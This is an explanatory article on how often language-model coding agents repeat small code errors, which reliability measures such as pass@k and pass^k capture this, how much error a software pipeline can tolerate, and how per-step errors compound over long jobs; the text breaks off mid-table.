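# Small repeated errors in code written by language models: how to measure them, how many a programming pipeline can tolerate, and how to keep within that limit

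## How models write code in a pipeline, and what counts as a repeated small error

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Software companies now use these models to write and change code, often in an automated pipeline, which is a chain of programs that takes a request, produces a change to the code, tests it and, if nothing stops it, sends it to users. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

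Some errors in this code are minor, such as a missing import, an off-by-one comparison, or the name of a package that doesn't exist. Each takes a minute to fix once somebody notices it. But a pipeline that makes thousands of changes can repeat the same error many times, and nobody may look closely at each change. Its owners therefore need to know how often errors repeat, how many the software can tolerate, and how unstable output (different code from the same request) affects the pipeline.

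### From tokens to a coding agent

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, handles a request. Software translates the request into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software translates those back into text. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. A wrong token stays in the text, so the model computes every later token from text that contains the error.

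Suppose a model is writing a function that should accept people aged 18 or over, and the code so far reads `return age`. The model might give `>=` a probability of 0.97 and `>` a probability of 0.03 (invented figures, ignoring all other tokens). About three out of 100 attempts will then produce a function that rejects people who are exactly 18, or about 97 if the two probabilities are swapped.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the model's raw score for token i is z_i, the chance of drawing that token at temperature T is

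```
P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the chance of the wrong sign falls from 3% to about 0.1%, and at T = 2 it rises to about 15%. As T approaches zero, the routine always picks the most probable token. Lowering T therefore reduces errors only when the most probable token is right. If the wrong sign has a probability of 97%, a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 99.9%.

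A related setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. For Anthropic's Claude models, according to AWS's *Request and Response*, the sampler adds up token probabilities from the largest down and drops the remaining tokens once the total reaches a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9, the sampler could never pick the sign with a 3% probability.

The most useful amount of randomness depends on the number of attempts at each problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that for one small model a temperature of 0.2 worked best with a single attempt per problem and 0.8 with 100 attempts, since more randomness gives more varied attempts. Users of a hosted model, which they reach over a network and whose operator controls the hardware, software and updates, may not be able to adjust the randomness. OpenRouter's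 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature and top-p among the settings that have no effect on the model. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, could not set a temperature for OpenAI's o4-mini either.

On its own, a language model only produces text. A coding agent combines a model with a harness, a program that gives the model tools and context and controls when it stops. In the Codex loop that Bolin describes, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list files. The harness carries out each call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. One request can lead to hundreds of calls. Each call lengthens the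 prompt, but every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per query. When the conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and any details lost in the replacement can no longer guide the code.

A harness also controls when validation runs and how the agent recovers from failures, according to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). Harness code changes much faster than models do, and according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), updating it can fundamentally alter an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. An error rate therefore describes a model and a harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also defines the thing under test as that combination.

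A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task, however many queries it takes. Gunsilius and colleagues write the result of a run as a function of the prompt, the data and a random component, with the model, the tools and the settings fixed. Each time the request is repeated, the random component is drawn again.

### The path of a change, and three small errors

When the agent has finished, its change goes through the rest of the pipeline. The build compiles the code if the language requires it and fetches the packages the code depends on. Automated tests run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. A human or machine reviewer reads the differences between the old code and the new. An approved change is merged into the main code base and then released to users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a case that seems to have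 gone well, in which the tests pass and the reviewer has a compact change to read. Even then, the records may not show whether another run would have given the same result, or whether the tests covered the behavior that mattered.

An escaped fault is a faulty change that passes every check and reaches users. A hypothetical pipeline makes 1,000 small code changes a month, and its checks catch 90% of the faulty ones. Its owners set a tolerance of 2 escaped faults a month. Because one in ten faulty changes escapes, at most 20 of the 1,000 changes, or 2%, can be faulty before checking.

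A small error is a local mistake in generated code that is easy to fix once someone notices it. Here are three examples in Python.

```python
# 1. Missing import: the line "import math" is absent
def circle_area(radius):
    return math.pi * radius ** 2

# 2. Wrong boundary: the rule is "18 or over"
def may_vote(age):
    return age > 18

# 3. Invented package: suppose nobody has published "dateparse_quick"
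import dateparse_quick
```

The missing import causes an error the first time anything calls the function, so almost any test will find it. The invented package stops the program at once, unless someone has since published a package under that name. The wrong boundary is harder to catch because the function still gives correct answers for ages 17 and 30, so it will pass a test suite that tries only those two ages. An error counts as small if the repair is small, however much damage the error does. The same one-character mistake in a payment limit could cost a company a lot of money.

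### Four kinds of repetition

A repeated error is the same mistake made again, and "again" can mean four different things.

An error can recur when the same request is rerun. For example, someone asks for the voting function ten times, and eight of the ten versions use `>`. The same error can also appear in different tasks, as when an agent omits `import math` from a geometry function one week and from a pricing function the next. Different models can share an error, as when two companies' models invent the same package name. An error can also persist after feedback, when the harness passes the error message back to the model and the new version contains the same mistake.

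These do not have to occur together. The wrong boundary might appear in every rerun of one request, because the request was vague about 18-year-olds, but in no other task. A missing import might be common across tasks but disappear after one error message. The remedies also differ. A second attempt can help when reruns vary, but it does little against a mistake that appears in nearly all of them, and a second model helps only if it does not share the mistake.

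Rerunning a task may avoid a random error, which appears in only some runs, but is unlikely to avoid a systematic error, which appears in nearly every run. The difference is one of degree. Chen and colleagues print three short programming problems on which the same model had a 0.9, a 0.17 and a 0.005 chance of passing in a single attempt. The model would fail the last problem about 199 times in 200, so that failure is systematic for practical purposes.

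A systematic error can come from the task instead of the model. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most often broken. Its example is a task that asks for a script without specifying a file location, but whose tests look for the script in one particular place.

### Rates and their denominators

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. In one month in the invented pipeline, 20 of the 1,000 changes contain one error each. In further invented figures, the changes comprise 50,000 new lines and mention packages 2,000 times, and 5 of the 20 errors are package names the model made up. The agent generated 3,000 versions of code to produce these changes. Of those versions, 150 contained an error, and the agent repaired most of them before handing the change over.

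| Errors counted against | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 20 / 50,000 | 0.04% |
| Package mentions (invented names only) | 5 / 2,000 | 0.25% |
| Changes | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Generations | 150 / 3,000 | 5% |

The error rate for the same month is either 0.04% or 5%, depending on the unit counted, and only the rate per change can be compared with the owners' limit of 2%. Published results have the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues write that results on an earlier benchmark, APPS, were reported both as the share of problems solved correctly and as the share of unit tests passed. A program that passes nine of its ten tests scores 90% when tests are counted but is a failure when solved problems are counted.

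For agents the usual denominator is the run. The pass rate, also written pass@1, is the share of all runs that succeed. Two further measures describe several runs of the same task. The any-run pass rate, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The all-runs pass rate, pass^k, is the chance that every one of them does; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. If a task has a chance p of success in each run, and the runs are independent, then

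```
pass@1 = p
pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per run, which succeeds in all of three runs only about 42% of the time (0.75³). This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs often influence one another or share a source of trouble, in which case the formula no longer holds.

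Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate these measures from n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, the estimates are

```
pass@k: 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Both formulas use every possible group of k recorded runs. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in 28 of them, so pass^2 is 62%. Both failed in one pair, so pass@2 is 98%. Inserting 0.8 into the simpler formulas would give 64% and 96%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut overstates pass^k on average because it can count the same recorded run twice in a group, as if it were two separate attempts.

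The right measure depends on how the pipeline uses the attempts. A high pass@k is useful only if a later step, such as a good set of tests, can pick out the attempt that worked. If each change ships after a single attempt, pass@1 determines the expected number of failures, and pass^k shows whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports all three measures for three runs per task and counts an agent as consistent when its pass@1 is close to its pass^3.

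### Two models with the same pass rate

Consider two invented models. Model A always fails 5% of tasks and always passes the rest. Model B can do every task but fails each of them 5% of the time. Both have a pass rate of 95%. Over five runs per task they look quite different:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| Any-run pass rate, pass@5 | 95% | 99.99997% |
| All-runs pass rate, pass^5 | 95% | 77% |

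B's figures come from 1 − 0.05^5 and 0.95^5. For A, each task's chance is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it.

A's errors are all systematic, while B's are all random. Retrying A wastes money, but its owners can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. B will nearly always succeed on a second attempt, provided that a check detects the first failure, but its owners can't list in advance the tasks it will fail. Out of 100 tasks, about 23 will fail at least once in five runs, and in another five runs a different set of about 23 will fail.

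In the invented pipeline, either model would produce about 50 faulty changes a month on first attempts, which is above the limit of 20. About 5 of them would reach users, assuming the checks catch 90% of each model's faults. That assumption is risky for model A, because a check that misses one of its faults will probably miss it again whenever the same kind of task comes up.

One run per task is not enough to tell the two models apart. It is also weak evidence of whether an agent has improved or got worse. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking pass rates over large batches of runs instead of blocking a code change based on one noisy evaluation.

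The average pass rate alone is not enough to work out the all-runs pass rate either. A passes 95% of its runs, and computing 0.95^5 from that average gives an all-runs pass rate of 77%, which is wrong by 18 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute pass@k and pass^k for each task first and then average the results. The two calculations differ widely on *τ-bench*. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of runs on retail customer-service tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on about 2% of them. The measured figure was about 25%, so its success must have been close to certain on a fair number of tasks.

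Real models combine both patterns in different proportions. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 100 programming problems. Qwen-Turbo was closest to A, with a pass rate of 34.4% and 32% of problems passed in all five runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was closest to B, with a pass rate of 53.8% but only 36% of problems passed in all five runs.

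## Set the error rate that the software can tolerate

The invented pipeline limits faulty changes to 2% because it can tolerate at most 2 escaped faults a month. Another product might tolerate 50 a month, or none, depending on what an escaped fault does to its users and owners. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

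### From the cost of a fault to a limit on faulty changes

Suppose an average escaped fault costs the owners $3,000 in repairs, support calls and refunds, and they are willing to lose $6,000 a month in this way. (All costs for this pipeline are invented.) Dividing the second figure by the first gives their tolerance of 2 faults a month. The number that actually escapes is

```
escaped faults = changes × share faulty × share missed by checks
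             2 =  1,000  ×     0.02     ×        0.10
```

Rearranging the formula gives the limit on the agent:

```
largest share faulty = tolerance / (changes × share missed by checks)
```

With the tolerance fixed at 2, the limit changes quickly with the other two numbers.

| Changes a month | Faulty changes that the checks catch | Largest share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2% |
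| 1,000 | 95% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.4% |

A pipeline that makes five times as many changes must have one-fifth the error rate per change, unless its owners accept more damage or improve the checks.

The share of faulty changes that the checks miss depends on which errors the agent makes. Suppose that of the 20 faulty changes, 12 lack an import, 5 name an invented package and 3 have a wrong boundary. If the checks catch every missing import and invented package but only one of the three wrong boundaries, they miss 2 faults and the catch rate is 90%. If an updated model still makes 20 faulty changes a month, but all of them have wrong boundaries, the share of faulty changes stays at 2% while the same checks miss about 13 faults.

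### Compare the cost with writing the code by hand

Whether the pipeline is worth running depends on how it compares with writing the changes by hand. Assume that a developer's time costs $100 an hour. Writing a small change by hand takes 30 minutes, reviewing it takes 12, and reworking a faulty one takes another 30. The model costs $1 per change. Developers make a fault in 1% of their changes, and the checks catch 90% of those faults too.

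| Monthly cost of 1,000 changes | Agent, 2% faulty | By hand, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Review | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Rework of caught faults | $900 | $450 |
| Escaped faults | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $27,900 | $73,450 |

The break-even point is the share of faulty changes at which both columns cost the same:

```
break-even share = h + (H - G - R) / ((1 - m) × W + m × D)

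h = share of hand-written changes that are faulty    (0.01)
H = cost of writing one change by hand               ($50)
G = cost of generating one change                    ($1)
R = extra review that a generated change needs       ($0)
W = cost of reworking a caught fault                 ($50)
D = cost of an escaped fault                         ($3,000)
m = share of faulty changes that the checks miss     (0.10)
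```

These figures give an error rate of 15.2%. At that rate, the pipeline would cost no more than hand-written code, but about 15 faults would reach users every month, more than seven times the owners' tolerance. That tolerance is therefore the stricter limit here.

Longer reviews can change that. If reviewers need 36 minutes for a generated change instead of 12, R is $40 and the break-even share drops to 3.6%. More expensive faults also lower the break-even share. At $100,000 per escaped fault and the original review time, it is 1.5%, below the 2% that the pipeline allows. As the cost of a fault rises, the break-even share approaches the developers' own 1%, because the savings on writing code cover fewer extra escaped faults.

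A team can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to spend on a better check. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so it makes sense only if it costs less than that. In the invented pipeline, a new check that catches one of the two escaping faults saves $3,000 a month and adds $50 of rework, so it is worth adding if it costs less than $2.95 per change.

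### How often people make mistakes

The developers' 1% is hard to replace with a real figure because published defect rates for human programmers usually count defects per thousand lines of code, while the pipeline's limit is set per change.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives a rough error rate per change from before language models wrote much code. In early 2018, Google's static analyzers, which search code for likely problems without running it, examined about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers pressed a "Please fix" button on the resulting warnings more than 5,000 times a day, or about once for every ten changes. The true share of faulty changes could be lower than 10%, because some requests concerned style and one change could attract several, or higher, because the analyzers recognized only certain patterns and the compiler had already rejected other errors.

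The definition of a defect matters just as much. During one week in May 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings about existing Java code, filed bug reports for 1,746 of them and fixed 640. Any of these three numbers could be used as the defect count for the same code. Many of the unfixed warnings pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to repair.

The measured error rate also depends on when errors are counted. Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, against 21% of those flagged in code already in the code base. Tests and reviewers had probably already caught the other real problems in that code. Comparing an agent's raw output with people's finished code therefore makes people look more accurate than they are. A team's own records are the best baseline, provided that they cover the same checks and similar tasks, because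 an agent that gets only the easy tasks will look more accurate than it is.

### One shared fault breaks the calculation

A forecast of 2 escaped faults a month is an average. If each of the 20 faulty changes independently has a 10% chance of escaping, more than 2 will escape in about one month in three. Owners who want to stay within the tolerance in 95% of months can allow only about 8 faulty changes a month, or 0.8% of all changes.

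Systematic errors cause a much larger problem. Imagine that all 20 faulty changes contain the same wrong boundary, and that the tests never try the boundary value. The share missed is then 100%:

```
1,000 × 0.02 × 1.00 = 20 escaped faults
```

The month's damage rises from $6,000 to $60,000 at the same cost per fault. Repairs may cost less than that, since a search for one mistake can find all 20 copies, but users have still encountered the mistake in 20 places.

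A long-run average can hide this. If a new shared fault appeared every month, and the checks had a 10% chance of missing each one, the average would still be 2 escapes a month. But no faults would escape in nine months out of ten, and 20 would escape in the tenth. If the same undetected fault came back every month, 240 would escape in a year, compared with a yearly tolerance of 24. For a mistake that the checks cannot detect, the limit is 2 changes in 1,000 (0.2%), a tenth of the general limit.

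### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services use error budgets as a standard way to keep failures within a limit. In site reliability engineering, Google's name for this work, a team sets a target, such as answering 99.999% of queries successfully in a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the error budget. In Google's example, an incident that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses 20% of the budget. The team may release new versions while some budget remains. If failures exhaust the budget, the team pauses releases and works on testing and resilience.

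The invented pipeline would have a budget of 6 escaped faults a quarter. A month with 4 would be acceptable if the other two months had no more than 2 in total. The shared boundary fault would use more than nine months' budget at once. Google also treats its reliability target as close to a maximum, because a service that greatly exceeds it has probably given up features or speed that its users would have preferred. By that reasoning, a pipeline whose faults never escape may have more checking than it needs.

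The pipeline's tolerance is a number of faulty changes, so it can't be taken directly from Google's budget, which is a number of failed requests. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a daily target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them. One faulty change that affects one request in 1,000 would cause 2,500 failures a day, ten times the allowance, while a fault on a page that nobody visits would cause none. Owners who already have an error budget should estimate how many requests a typical escaped fault affects, and for how long, before they set a limit on faults.

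The right target also depends on the business. Google describes a typical availability target of 99.9% for office services sold to companies, with contractual penalties for missing it. It set a lower target for YouTube after buying it in 2006 because rapid development mattered more there.

### Safety levels and aircraft

Industries in which a failure can kill people use much smaller numbers. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, and each corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. IEC (1997) listed the ranges in a draft of the first edition, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the same figures for functions that act on demand.

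| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act | Probability of dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures are easy to misquote. For functions that act on demand, 10⁻⁵ is the bottom of the SIL 4 range and the lowest probability of dangerous failure that the standard lets anyone claim for a single system of this kind. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead states that SIL 4 requires a probability below 10⁻⁵.

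It is just as easy to apply the table to the wrong thing. The SIL 2 range is for failures per occasion on which a safety function has to act. The invented pipeline's rate of 2 escaped faults per 1,000 code changes, or 0.002, falls within that range numerically, but it is a rate per change and so can't be compared with it. One escaped fault could make a safety function fail every time.

The standard applies its failure calculations to hardware, which wears out at random, and not to mistakes in code. It classes those mistakes as systematic because the program fails whenever the same conditions arise, even if the model that wrote it would make the mistake in only one run in 100. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), states that the probability of such failures can't in general be quantified. It instead prescribes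 methods for avoiding and controlling them. Developers may claim a safety integrity level only if they have met all the requirements, and a measured error rate for a coding agent can't substitute for meeting them. The second edition is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

The standard also limits when designers can multiply probabilities. Two checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1%, but only if they fail independently. To count as independent under IEC's rules, safety systems must use different approaches and types of equipment, be physically separate, and share no parts or procedures whose failure could disable them all. Otherwise, their designers need an analysis showing that joint failure is sufficiently unlikely. A model that reviews its own code would fall far short of these conditions,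 and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

Aviation's best-known target is a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, which the training company Sassofia (2024) gives as the upper limit in European guidance for a catastrophic failure condition. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target comes from an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. Pipeline owners can use the same method, even if their numbers are much larger, by deciding how much harm is acceptable overall and dividing it among the things that could cause it.

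Besides meeting the numerical limit, designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the aircraft survives. Regulators do not always require a probability when no one can work one out. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives the example of evacuation equipment. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation, so the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

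### How many false alarms developers accept

Stricter checks miss a smaller share of faults, but they usually reject more good changes too. Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives a limit of zero effective false positives for checks that stop the build and 10% for warnings shown during code review. If the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%, the team disables the analyzer until its authors improve it. The actual rate of effective false positives across all analyzers was just below 5%, according to Google's book on software engineering.

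To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, the checks must very rarely reject good changes. In the invented pipeline, they catch 18 faulty changes a month, so they can raise at most 2 false alarms. With 980 good changes a month, that means wrongly rejecting only about one in 500. If the checks wrongly rejected 2% of good changes, they would raise about 20 false alarms a month, more than the 18 real ones.

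Flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code, show the problems that too much random error can cause. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported flaky results in about 1.5% of test runs. Almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree, and when a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. The last figure can be so high because real breakages are rare. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, counted about 63,000 flaky tests out of 4.2 million in a week and considered even that a significant burden on engineers.

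People respond by ignoring the alarms. Micco describes developers who dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that their code had caused it. Google's *Testing Overview* adds that some engineers skipped slow or unreliable tests. If developers in the invented pipeline dismissed a quarter of the 18 genuine alarms, an average of 6.5 faults would escape each month instead of 2.

Google tried to reduce false alarms by letting teams mark a test as flaky. A marked test reported a failure only after failing three times in a row, so a 15-minute test took 45 minutes to report a real fault.

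### Which faults to keep out of the average

The argument for accepting small errors is that they are cheap to find and fix. The invented pipeline spends $900 a month on rework and saves $49,000 on writing. Google can correct a fault in its own online services at relatively low cost by releasing a new version, but this is harder with software that customers install themselves. The argument applies to internal tools, page layouts, routine reports and web services that can quickly return to an earlier version, because somebody is likely to notice a fault soon and the damage it can do is limited.

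A limit based on average cost fails when a few faults cause most of the damage. An average of $3,000 could come from 99 faults at about $1,000 each and one at $200,000. With 24 escapes a year, a $200,000 fault would occur about once every four years, and nobody could predict it from several years of good monthly figures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a good average, so they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

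The size of a mistake in the code is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. In 2014 a small error by human programmers, known as "goto fail", made a widely used security library accept invalid certificates. Google illustrates the difference between the groups with a contacts app. Engineers should quickly fix a bug that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service during the repair.

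A hard limit is one that savings elsewhere never justify exceeding, and the design should prevent any single mistake from causing the harm that the limit guards against. The limit can be above zero, since no pipeline can guarantee zero faults and even aviation works with a probability. Payments, access permissions, deletion of customer data, medical devices and vehicle controls need hard limits.

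Most companies have both kinds of code, so a single tolerance will be too strict for some of it and too loose for the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 monthly changes affect payments or permissions. The formula predicts an average of 0.1 escaped faults a month among these, or roughly one every ten months, and 1.9 a month among the other 950. The 0.1 is small next to a tolerance of 2, but owners who cannot accept even one such fault every ten months can add an hour of specialist review to each of the 50 changes. This costs $5,000 a month, and the pipeline still saves about $40,000 compared with writing everything by hand.

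It is hard to know which changes belong among the 50. A change to a shared date function may look harmless but alter customers' payment due dates. When a system combines functions of different safety levels, IEC applies the requirements of the highest level to all of them unless the developers can show that the parts are sufficiently independent.

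## Work out what many small errors do to a long job

The 2% limit applies to finished changes, but an agent makes each change in several steps. It might find the right file, edit a function, update the code that calls it and write a test. If every step has to succeed, a small error rate per step becomes a much larger one for the whole job.

### The chance that every step succeeds

Suppose a job has n steps and each goes wrong with probability p. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − p, the first two both succeed with probability (1 − p)², and so on:

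```
chance that the whole job succeeds = (1 - p)^n
```

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance for 1,000 steps is also about 37%. When the error rate p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of errors in n steps, which is one for both jobs.

The same formula gives the number of steps at which a job has an even chance of success. That number is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A gain of 0.9 percentage points looks small on a single step, but it allows a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

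To find the error rate that a pipeline can allow per step, its owners can turn the formula around:

```
largest error rate per step = 1 - (1 - largest share faulty)^(1/n)
```

If each change in the invented pipeline takes ten steps, the limit of 2% per change allows about 0.2% per step.

| Steps per change | Largest error rate per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% |
| 500 | 0.004% |

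An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would miss this limit by a wide margin. With ten steps per change, about 9.6% of its changes would be faulty, and about 10 faults a month would reach users.

### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step has the same error rate, and that nobody repairs a mistake before the job ends, but none of these is true of real jobs.

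Errors often come in groups. An agent that misreads a request may get all ten steps wrong. If this happened in 0.2% of jobs and nothing else went wrong, the error rate per step would still be 0.2%, but only 0.2% of changes would be faulty, instead of the roughly 2% expected if errors were independent.

Some jobs are also harder than others. Suppose half of all jobs are easy and have no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 37% of 100-step jobs will succeed. In fact 57% will, because all the easy jobs and 13% of the hard ones succeed. Over ten steps both figures are about 90%, so a team that tests only short jobs would not notice the difference.

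A longer job can make each step harder, which has the opposite effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same task at two lengths and checked each step separately. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists in the longer prompts seem to account for the largest part of the drop. Error rates per step measured on short test jobs may therefore underestimate the rates on long ones.

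Repair makes the most difference. If an agent finds and fixes a share r of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from p to p × (1 − r). With p at 1% and r at 90%, the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In the invented pipeline, an agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes could make a mistake in 1% of its steps and still meet the limit. It will probably repair more missing imports than wrong boundaries, which are harder to detect. Repairs also take extra steps, and each of those can introduce a new error.

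### A model's own earlier errors

A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so that any failures would come from carrying out the steps. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their context already contained their own errors from earlier turns, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Context length alone did not explain the effect, and larger models were no less prone to it. Letting the models think before answering reduced it.

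Self-conditioning affects the success rate only if the job can survive an error. In a job without repair, the first error ruins the job, so further errors make no difference. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% per step, rising to 3% once its context contains a mistake (invented figures). If it makes its first mistake at step 20 of 100, the expected number of mistakes in the remaining 80 steps rises from 0.8 to 2.4. This increase may occur even if the agent corrects the first mistake, because the faulty version is still in the conversation.

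Zhao's results from November 2026 do not show whether newer models still behave this way, because they concern the effect of a longer request on the opening steps, not the effect of errors already in the context. Thinking reduced self-conditioning in 2025, so a model that reasons before each step may be less prone to it, but a team would have to test that on its own agent. The team could copy the conversation just after a mistake, replace the mistake with correct code in one copy, and let the agent continue from both. Comparing runs that happened to contain an early mistake with runs that did not would be misleading, because a hard task causes more errors both early and late.

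### METR's time horizons

Counting steps is difficult when an agent decides how to do a job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

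METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them automatically. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time and T50 for the 50% horizon, the curve is

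```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)
```

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of T50 × (1/4)^(1/b).

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Horizons have grown a great deal since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, the test has few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for those.

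In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and models are still weaker at judgment than at coding.

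The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly how long a task they can do.

### A constant failure rate

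Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. This is the formula for n steps with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life:

```
chance of success = 0.5^(t / T50)
```

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for t:

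```
T80 / T50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32
```

METR's results for three models from 2025 all fall below this prediction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
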